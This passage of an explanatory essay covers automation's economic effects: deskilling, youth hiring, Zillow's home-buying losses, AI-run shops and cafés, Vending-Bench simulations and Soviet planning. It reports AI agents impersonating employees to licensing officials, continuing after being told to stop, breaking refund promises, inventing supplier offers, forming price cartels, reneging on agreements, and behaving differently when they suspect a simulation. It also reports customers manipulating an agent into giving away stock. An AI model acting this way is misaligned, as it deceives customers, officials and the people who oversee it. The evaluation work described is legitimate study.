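Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' skills in controlling the aircraft and scanning instruments were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, planning the next step and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that thinking skills fade sooner than physical ones, and supervising automated equipment depends mainly on thinking skills.

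Medicine provides a more recent case. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

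A drop of 6 percentage points would matter for patients, but the study was not a randomised trial, and the doctors were much busier in the second period. The centres' examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, also below the original rate without it. Since other trials show that such tools usually help doctors find more adenomas, the patients in the second period may have had fewer to find, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Some loss of skill is still plausible, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

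Workers can also learn from AI assistance. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggested replies from an AI system. Agents with the system solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced solved about 30% more. During outages, agents who had used the system for some time still worked faster than they had before getting it. They seem to have learned from the suggestions, which drew on the habits of the best agents.

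Which effect dominates may depend on the form of the help. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). When later working alone, students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. A firm that wants its staff to stay capable could similarly ask for their own decision before showing them the software's, and occasionally switch the software off to see how well they perform without it.

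### Fewer first jobs

Staff who keep their skills will eventually retire, so a firm also needs beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

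The 19% is a gap relative to less-exposed young workers, not the share of jobs that disappeared. If employment in both groups had started at 100 and the less-exposed group had risen to 110, for instance, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at 89, a fall of 11%. The estimate covers all the effects of AI on an occupation, including those of chatbots that write code or answer customers, and doesn't separate out the effects of software that manages people.

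Other events could have caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of that year, so a decline that began before then would suggest a cause other than AI.

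Remote work is another possible reason for firms to hire fewer beginners. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and beginners learn less when nobody sits beside them. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code, especially if they were junior. A firm whose experienced staff work from home might therefore stop hiring people it would have to train.

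Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the decline at 16% in the November 2025 version of their paper and reported that the result held when they left out technology firms and jobs suited to remote work. They also compared workers within the same firm, which should remove the effect of a shock that hits all of a firm's staff equally. These checks weaken both rival explanations, but higher interest rates might still lead a firm to cut beginners first in particular occupations. The declines were concentrated where AI replaces tasks instead of assisting with them, which fits the AI explanation better than the others.

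A lasting fall in the hiring of beginners would take years to reduce the supply of experts, including the people needed to check AI's work. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, training takes five years, and an expert then works for 25 years. The profession needs 40 new experts a year to maintain its size. If it cuts its intake by 19%, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for the first five years, then falls by about 8 a year at first and eventually settles at 810. If AI lets 810 experts do the work of 1,000, that will be enough. If it doesn't, the profession will have too few experts, and any extra recruits will take five years to train. An individual firm has little reason to prevent this, because competitors can hire the people it has paid to train.

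## What happens when software runs a whole business?

When software sets only a firm's prices or its rota, people still run the rest of the firm and may notice the software's mistakes. Zillow, an American property website, relied on a model for much more in its Zillow Offers service, launched in 2018. The service bought houses for cash at prices based largely on computer estimates, then repaired and resold them within months. Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close the service.

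### Buying the houses a model overvalues

Suppose every house in a suburb is worth $300,000, and a model's estimate is equally likely to be $20,000 too high, exactly right or $20,000 too low. The company offers each owner the estimated price. The owners know what their neighbours' houses sold for, so all of those offered $320,000 accept, half of those offered $300,000 accept, and nobody takes $280,000. The company pays an average of

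(320,000 + ½ × 300,000) / 1.5 ≈ $313,333.

The buyer overpays by $13,333 a house, even though its estimates are right on average, because sellers accept the offers that err in their favour. Economists call this adverse selection. In the retailer's promotions described earlier, the software itself chose the promotions that looked best, partly because of lucky errors in its estimates.

Cutting every offer by $13,333 doesn't solve the problem, because then only the owners of overvalued houses accept. The company pays them $306,667, so it still loses $6,667 on each house and buys fewer of them. The business can work if owners will take less for a quick sale. If they accept $15,000 less to avoid viewings and delays, and the company lowers its original offers by that much, it pays $298,333 on average. That leaves only $1,667 a house for repairs and other costs, unless it also charges a fee.

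The company also has to predict what a house will sell for months later. If the whole market slows, the forecast is wrong for every house at once.

Zillow's accounts for the third quarter of 2021 show that it bought 9,680 houses, sold 3,032 and wrote down the value of its unsold houses by $304 million. Its annual report put the home-buying business's loss for the year at $881 million. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that managers had also raised offers to buy more houses, so forecasting was not the only cause of the loss. The accounts don't show how much of the loss came from adverse selection.

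### A shop in an office

A much smaller trial gave software more control. For about a month in 2025, an LLM agent sold goods from a small fridge and some baskets in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers by chat. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, acted as the wholesaler and restocked the fridge and baskets.

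The shop lost money. Its customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, talked the agent into discounts and free goods. One asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent bought a large batch of cubes and sold them at a loss. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost all the customers were staff, the agent announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

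Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, describes a more successful business. Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. They gave the agent a web browser, customer records and a way to collect payment before ordering, and added each item's cost to the stock list. They also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

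Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. It set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently, approving about eight for each one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Neither objected to a proposed contract to lock in the price of onions for January, which would have broken a 1958 US law. People stepped in then, and also when the shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

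The two phases don't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions also changed and Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. But Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the system later manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A store and a café

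On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna orders the goods, sets the prices, keeps the books and schedules the staff. It had a budget of $100,000 and forecast a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

After five months, the store had just over $60,000 of its $100,000 budget left and had made about $20,000 in sales, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The true loss is almost certainly more than $40,000, because Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs separately. Rent of $7,500 a month and about $20,000 for use of the AI model would have left about $62,500 of the budget and sales combined, before any spending on stock or wages. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*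 reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, which may be a fuller count or a confusion with the amount left.

Some of the agent's mistakes are obvious. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, when the usual price is $25. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the store with no staff and forced it to close. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and often messaged staff late at night. Andon Labs has had to intervene several times because the agent didn't reliably follow employment law.

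In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI agent, had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna had given the worker warnings and extra training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its policies. People also reviewed the decision and carried it out, so Luna still needed human managers.

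The company's café in Stockholm also struggled at first. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026). The café opened in mid-April and by May had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000 (AJC, 2026). Much of the spending was on one-off setup costs, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the café could eventually cover its costs. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a software vendor's summary, says that Google's Gemini model lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model replaced it.

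The emails Mona sent to the alcohol licensing office are more worrying than the eggs. Mona wrote in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to answer a person faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did it again under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

### A simulated year of trading

A real shop produces results slowly, and nobody can rerun it with a different model, so Andon Labs also uses Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. In the original version, which its founders published in February 2025, the agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But the model's results varied widely. In one run, it wrongly concluded that the business had failed, tried to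 close it, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

The second version covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. These scores can't be compared with the first version's. The first three figures below come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and the last from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

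| Model | Final balance | Share of the estimated result for a strong human strategy ($63,000) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |

The human figure is Andon Labs' own estimate of what a good strategy could earn, so nobody has shown that a person would reach it.

Progress has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The newer model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its vending machine mostly empty. It did better when set to reason less. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's limited working memory, so it had to summarise its past more often and lost details.

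### Profit at other people's expense

The agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after one year, so a customer's goodwill counts only if it brings in money before the year ends. Suppose that refusing a $2 refund loses a customer who brings in 50 cents of profit a week. Refusing in January lowers the final balance, but refusing in the last three weeks of December raises it, because the customer would have brought in at most $1.50 by the end of the year. A real owner would also count the profit lost in the following year.

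Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because every dollar counted. In a version with several competing vending machines, it agreed on a price for bottled water with a rival. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model, Claude Fable 5, that told a supplier about a cheaper offer that didn't exist. The model also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

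Some agents also broke agreements with their rivals. In one contest, where drinks cost each machine $1.50 a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises the same report, says that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, one. These counts measure dishonesty towards competitors, not harm to buyers, who are better off when a price agreement breaks down.

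The agents often suspected or knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated too. Opus 4.8 at times considered whether the simulation might punish collusion. This makes the results harder to apply to real firms, because an agent may behave worse when it thinks nobody can get hurt. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that nobody has shown that models can tell a test from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

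There is some evidence for both views. In July, Luna, then running on Fable 5, recorded no issue when a worker opened the store 91 minutes late, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The same model that built cartels in simulations was lenient with a worker in a real store, though the instructions and the task were different. But Mona's emails went to real officials. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 deceived less often than the company's other recent models, TechFeed reports. Days later, Andon Labs published its findings on the model's false claims to suppliers. The two companies used different tests, so both results could be right.

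### Failures reported at ordinary firms

Two widely repeated cases come from a CNBC article by Barbara Booth. In one, a customer service agent granted refunds that it shouldn't have to get good reviews. In the other, a drinks manufacturer's system failed to recognise cans with holiday labels, and the company made far too many. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* retells both as real events but names neither firm. Both are anecdotes, because there is no company, date or set of accounts to check.

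Both anecdotes are plausible, and they illustrate different problems. The refund agent improved its proxy metric by giving away the firm's money. The drinks system misread its surroundings, and a fixed limit on daily production would have contained the damage whatever the label looked like.

In a better-documented case, Starbucks confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had dropped an AI tool for counting milk, syrups and other stock. The company had announced the tool nine months earlier, and there had been reports of inaccurate counts. Such errors carry over into orders. If a café wants 60 cartons of milk and has 20, but the software counts 40, a base-stock rule orders 20 instead of 40. An agent running a whole business would depend on similar counts, though this tool only tracked stock.

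### Which failures will better models fix?

Paying a fraudulent wholesaler is a capability failure, because the agent tries to buy goods and doesn't get them. Keeping a customer's refund is a problem with the agent's goal, because the agent does what its instructions or training reward even though the customer loses money. Better models should make fewer capability mistakes, but they may also find more ways to profit at others' expense. The results for Opus 5 fit this prediction. It set the record, but it also broke the most agreements in its contest, invented rival offers and ignored complaints that deserved refunds.

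Models that behaved badly didn't always perform better. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) relays a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with honest tactics. Altman has a stake in the result because his company makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs also found that the model never accepted an offer to collude in its later contests. Fable 5 proposed all the cartels in those contests and finished last. Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception that Andon Labs had seen in the models before it, so a developer can apparently improve conduct from one model to the next, although much of that gain was lost with Fable 5. Each model had only a few runs, which is too few to show how conduct and ability are related.

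The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate. Anthropic suspects that the agent's apparent incompetence in selling tungsten cubes at a loss came from being too eager to please, because its training rewarded helpfulness. More intelligence alone wouldn't necessarily fix that. Petersson has said that more ruthless models were more profitable in tests, so an owner who corrects for excessive kindness could end up with an agent that cheats customers.

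Who bears the loss from a failure may matter more than the kind of failure. Andon Labs can see that its store is losing money and has a strong reason to correct the cause. A firm whose agent fixes prices or ignores refunds sees higher profits, and may not look for the cause until customers leave or a regulator contacts it. No real trial has tested this over several years. Andon Market has been open for only six months, and its staff have guaranteed pay from Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026). Its owner also wants to find the agent's faults, which an ordinary owner with a profitable agent might prefer not to do.

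## Can computers plan a whole economy?

An AI agent that runs a shop can look up what wholesalers and nearby shops charge. Software that planned a whole economy would have no outside prices to consult, because the planners would own the wholesalers and the shops. Economists have argued for a century about whether planning can work under those conditions. Faster computers help mainly with computing the plan, but planners also have to decide what it should achieve, gather the facts it depends on, and get people to report honestly and carry it out.

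### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) started the debate by arguing that a socialist state couldn't tell which methods of production were wasteful. Suppose the state can build a railway through a hill with 1,000 tonnes of steel and 500 workers, or around the hill with 3,000 tonnes and 200 workers. In a market economy, an engineer multiplies these quantities by the prices of steel and labour and picks the cheaper route. If the state owns every mine and steelworks, nobody really buys or sells steel, so it has no market price and the engineer can't compare the costs of the two routes.

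Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for copper. If factories want 120 tonnes and the mines supply 100, it raises the price, and if copper piles up, it lowers the price. In *The Computer and the Market*, an essay from the 1960s, he thought a computer could solve all the equations for these prices in less than a second, and asked "so what's the trouble?" He added that a computer could correct wrong prices before anyone traded at them, whereas wrong prices in a market affect real firms and workers and can cause slumps. But Lange accepted that some economic problems might be too large for any computer, and that shoppers would still have to confirm its forecasts of what they wanted.

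Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the main difficulty in planning an economy is gathering facts scattered among millions of people, not solving the equations that use them. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. When a statistician adds these facts together, the details that matter for the decision are lost. Prices let people act on such knowledge without sending it to a planner. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why.

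Lange's two proposals differ in how well they answer Hayek. With trial-and-error prices, factory managers can still use what they know, because the board tells them only the prices. If a computer solves the equations instead, someone has to send it all that knowledge first. Both proposals also depend on managers following the rules even though they don't own the factory or keep its profits.

### What targets did in Soviet industry

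Soviet planners relied mainly on output targets and allocations of materials, and managers' bonuses depended on meeting the targets. The best-known story about these targets, in which a factory meets its target for tonnes of nails by making one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine Krokodil. There is no good evidence that any factory did this.

The documented cases are less absurd. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners counted them by the tonne. Alec Nove, a British economist who studied the Soviet Union, collected similar examples. Steel mills rolled sheet too thick when their targets were in tonnes, and textile mills wove cloth too narrow when their targets were in metres of length.

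Targets for gross value caused a different problem, because gross value included the cost of materials. Suppose a factory has to make coats worth 6,000 roubles. If each coat takes 20 roubles of cloth and 10 of labour, the factory has to make 200 coats, but if each takes 50 roubles of cloth and the same labour, it has to make only 100. The factory can therefore meet its target with half the work by wasting expensive cloth.

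Managers also distorted the information that planners used. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner interviewed people who had worked in Soviet industry before they emigrated. They described managers who understated what their factories could make, asked for more materials than they needed and hoarded the surplus. Emigrants may have remembered the worst, but the Soviet press complained about the same habits.

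Poor allocation of resources was also a problem, and perhaps a bigger one than such gaming. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's partly fictional book about Soviet planning, says that the book blames poor allocation more. The two problems are hard to separate, because planners allocated materials using figures that managers had a reason to falsify. Still, targets achieved some of what the state wanted, and Soviet output of steel and weapons grew very quickly for decades.

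### Why managers held back

A manager who beat the target could expect a higher one the next year. Martin Weitzman analysed this in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a factory's target is 100 tonnes and its manager earns a bonus of 6 roubles for each tonne above it. Each year, the planners move the target halfway towards actual output, so producing 110 tonnes raises the next year's target to 105.

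One extra tonne this year earns the manager 6 roubles. It also raises next year's target by half a tonne, which costs 3 roubles of bonus, and the following year's by a quarter of a tonne, which costs 1.50, and so on. If the manager values money a year from now 10% less than money today, these losses are worth about 5 roubles. In general, when the bonus is *b*, the interest rate is *r* and the target moves by a share *k* of the gap, an extra tonne is worth

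*b* × *r*/(*r* + *k*) = 6 × 0.1/0.6 = 1 rouble.

If the manager values the effort of making the tonne at 2 roubles, he or she would make it under a fixed target but not under the ratchet. Planners could promise to leave the target alone, but they would be tempted to raise it once they saw what the factory could do.

The ratchet is weaker for a manager who expects to move to another factory soon, and stronger for a patient one. At an interest rate of 1%, the extra tonne is worth only 12 kopecks. Patience had the opposite effect in the plant that skipped its upkeep, where a controller that valued the future more behaved better. An RL controller rewarded for beating a target based on its own past output could also learn to hold back, although its engineers could use a simulator to test how much it can produce.

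### Kantorovich's shadow prices

In the late 1930s, a Soviet plywood trust asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide its work among different machines. His solution became linear programming, a method for finding the plan with the highest total value when resources are limited and every relationship is linear.

Suppose a workshop has 120 metres of cloth and 90 machine-hours. A sheet uses 2 metres and 1 hour, and planners value it at 4 points. A coat uses 3 metres and 3 hours, and they value it at 9. If *x* is the number of sheets and *y* the number of coats, the workshop should maximise 4*x* + 9*y* subject to

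2*x* + 3*y* ≤ 120 and *x* + 3*y* ≤ 90.

| Plan | Cloth used (metres) | Machine-hours used | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sheets | 120 | 60 | 240 |
| 30 coats | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| 30 sheets and 20 coats | 120 | 90 | 300 |

The mixed plan is best because it uses up both resources. One more metre of cloth would raise the value of the best plan by 1 point, to 301, and one more machine-hour would raise it by 2 points, to 302. These gains are called shadow prices. They give planners a substitute for the market prices that Mises said planners would lack.

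Shadow prices also let a workshop make decisions without seeing the whole plan. Suppose a designer proposes a shirt that needs 1 metre of cloth and 2 hours. If cloth is worth 1 point per metre and time is worth 2 points per hour, the shirt uses 5 points of resources, so the workshop should make it only if planners value a shirt at more than 5 points.

### Twelve million products

Could planners do this for every product in a country? Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, argued that the calculation would be too large. If a problem has *n* quantities to choose and *m* constraints, and *ε* is the error the planners will accept, the best guarantee he knew for the number of steps is proportional to

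(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*).

Nove put the number of distinct Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million. A desktop computer of 2012 could solve a planning problem with that many quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan also has to specify where each product goes. With just 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion quantities. If the number of constraints grows with the number of quantities, a problem 1,000 times as large takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long, so one plan would take about a thousand years.

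Shalizi also answered several likely replies. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, since allowing an error of 1% instead of 0.01% only halves the computation. As far as anyone knows, calculating prices alone is as hard as calculating the whole plan. If planners split the economy into small problems and solved each one separately, the parts would compete for the same workers and materials, much as firms do. Fixed costs make planning harder. For example, a flight to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it carries only one passenger. No general method solves large problems of this kind quickly.

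The thousand-year figure is less decisive than it looks. In 2022, the fastest supercomputer passed a billion billion operations a second, very roughly ten million times the speed of a 2012 desktop. If the work divided perfectly among its processors, the thousand years would shrink to under an hour, or to about a week if the smaller problem took three minutes instead of one second. Real programs don't divide that well. With a million locations instead of a thousand, the same machine would need millions of years.

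In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who advocate computer planning, set planners an easier task than finding the best possible plan. Planners start from a list of final goods and calculate what materials are needed to make them. The calculation is short because most products use few inputs directly. If each of 12 billion entries depends on 100 others and the computer goes through them all 50 times, it needs 60 trillion multiplications, which take about a minute at a trillion a second. A consistent plan therefore looks feasible, but people must still choose the list of goods and the methods of production.

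Computers also need accurate numbers. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post about Soviet planning, recounts a researcher's complaint that cleaning the data took 90% of his time. Shalizi thinks honest errors are manageable if they are unbiased, but knows of no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to the planners.

### Choosing what to maximise

In the workshop example, planners valued a coat at 9 points. If they raised that value to 13, the best plan would be 30 coats and no sheets. The computer finds the best plan for whatever values it receives, so someone has to decide how many coats a sheet is worth, and do the same for millions of other goods.

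Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, such as three nappies for every towel, and maximising the number of sets. As Shalizi points out, someone then has to choose the proportions. Voters could choose between broad summaries of several plans, but officials would have to fill in the details, which also favour some people over others. A dictator knows no better than anyone else how to value 12 million products.

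People may also dislike the result of a plan they voted for. In a market, producers quickly learn what people don't want because it goes unsold. But markets give more weight to the wants of people with more money, so Shalizi sees a case for combining them with a more equal distribution of income. A planned economy could keep shops and use sales to revise its plan, as Lange proposed, but there would be no sales figures for schools, roads or clean air.

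### Two networks

Two governments tried to use computer networks to manage industry. In the Soviet Union, Viktor Glushkov, who headed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a network called OGAS in the early 1960s. He wanted to link a main computer centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 local terminals. Factories would report to the network as they worked, and planners would use it to keep supplies and production in balance.

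The Soviet Union never built OGAS, the national computer network that Viktor Glushkov proposed for managing the economy. The Politburo considered the plan in 1970, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. The government instead paid for separate computer systems in ministries and factories, many of which couldn't exchange data. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames rivalry between ministries that didn't want to give up control of their information. The expense was also a reason for caution, since Glushkov himself estimated that the network would cost 20 billion roubles.

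Chile's Cybersyn was smaller and partly worked. Salvador Allende's government had taken over many companies, and in 1971 it hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help run them. Factories sent figures on output, materials and absences by telex to Santiago, where a program on a mainframe compared them with their expected range. If a figure fell outside that range, the program alerted the factory first. Higher officials heard about it only if the factory didn't fix the problem in time. Beer's design therefore left managers more freedom than Soviet planning did.

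When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find shortages and direct the lorries it still had. The strike is good evidence that quick messages help in an emergency, but telex operators did much of this without the planning software. The project also included a simulator of the whole economy, which remained experimental, and a futuristic control room that never ran the country's industry. According to the historian Eden Medina, about a quarter of the nationalised companies had joined in some form by May 1973. That September, the army overthrew Allende, and the new regime abandoned the project.

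Politics ended OGAS and Cybersyn before either could show whether computers could plan an economy. OGAS never ran, and Cybersyn ran too briefly, during high inflation and political conflict, for anyone to measure its effect on output. Even if OGAS had worked as designed, managers could have sent it the same false figures, only faster. Automatic meters and records from both suppliers and customers would have made some of the false figures easier to catch.

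### Does AI answer Hayek?

The collapse of Soviet communism discredited central planning for more than a generation, as Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) note in their history of the debate. AI has revived the question. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that sufficiently powerful AI would weaken Hayek's objection to central planning by turning local knowledge into data that a firm can copy and by letting headquarters process far more data at once. A shopkeeper once knew best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now find this in its sales records.

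One model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Managers who own their café have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because they could still use that knowledge if they left the chain. If nobody else can acquire the knowledge, local ownership works better in the model, as Hayek would expect. If AI can copy it, headquarters may do better by coordinating the cafés.

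Let *λ* be how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and *α* the share of its uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. If there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can keep track of *K* of them, central ownership is certain to be better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can track only 50, coordination has to make effort about 2.4 times as valuable. If AI lets it track all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

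Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local because AI may lack data on rare situations, distant controllers may react too slowly, and laws may require a person to decide. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. They also warn that concentrated economic control could lead to concentrated political power. Hitzig had a professional interest in the subject, since their slides for the chapter list OpenAI as one of her affiliations.

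In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that the same technology could help small firms. A chain's headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to copy, such as how to forecast demand and manage suppliers. If a café owner can get that knowledge from an AI model, they may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

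His doubt seems right. The model includes managers' effort but not their lies, and false reports were a large part of the Soviet problem. AI can reduce the need for reports when tills and sensors record the facts directly. But sales records show what people bought at particular prices from the goods on offer. They are much less useful for predicting whether a product that nobody has made yet will sell, and someone with their own money at stake has a stronger reason to find out. AI therefore weakens Hayek's argument most for routine decisions, such as restocking ice cream, and least for new ones.

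### Planning inside firms

Large companies already plan a great deal. In the 1980s, the head office of the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Herbert Simon, an economist who studied organisations, wrote in 1991 that a visitor from Mars would see mostly organisations on Earth, with markets as thin lines between them.

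Firms such as Walmart show that one organisation can coordinate thousands of sites, and some socialists take them as proof that planning works on a large scale. But Walmart plans using wages, rents and wholesale prices that it largely takes from markets. It can measure its objective, profit, and its customers can shop elsewhere if it plans badly. A planner of the whole economy would have none of these advantages.

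### Taxes designed by software

Software can also help design the rules of a market economy instead of planning its output. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to set income taxes in a small simulated world where workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. A second program set the tax rates and received a higher reward when the workers were both productive and equal.

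An early version of the work from 2020 reported that the program's taxes improved the combination of equality and productivity by 16% compared with taxes set by a standard formula from tax economics. The workers learned to respond to each new tax, which addresses the Lucas critique inside the simulation. Some learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income, and the program had to allow for this.

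The program's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. On this measure, an economy with output of 80 and equality of 0.7 scores 56, while one with output of 100 and equality of 0.5 scores 50. Someone who cared more about output would choose the second. The researchers had to decide for the program how to weigh equality against output, much as Kantorovich's planners had to value sheets and coats.

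A successor, *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaced the simulated workers with up to 100 LLM agents, whose incomes and backgrounds came from American census data. Another LLM proposed the tax rates, which again scored higher than the standard formula on the researchers' measure of welfare. The agents may not respond to taxes as real people would, and neither project tested its taxes on a real economy.

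In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tried letting people choose the objective. They had groups of four players, some richer than others, decide how much to pay into a shared fund, and they trained a program to divide the proceeds in the way that would win the most votes. The program took account of how much each player had given relative to what they could afford, and players preferred its division to several standard rules. They voted after trying the rival schemes, each of which divided only a single fund. This would be harder to do with a national budget, because it has thousands of parts and voters can't try out several versions first.

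## Could an automated economy grow while serving people less?

Firms in a market economy mostly make what someone will pay for. Because households do most of the spending, growth has usually given people more of what they want. Automation could weaken that link if firms count faulty work as output, or if machines take over much of the earning and spending. Some economists also argue that growth was a poor goal even before automation.

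### Cheap work and costly checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs a person to check the result. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any mental task.) In the simplest version of their model,

cost of automating = *i*/*K* and cost of checking = *wt*/*S*.

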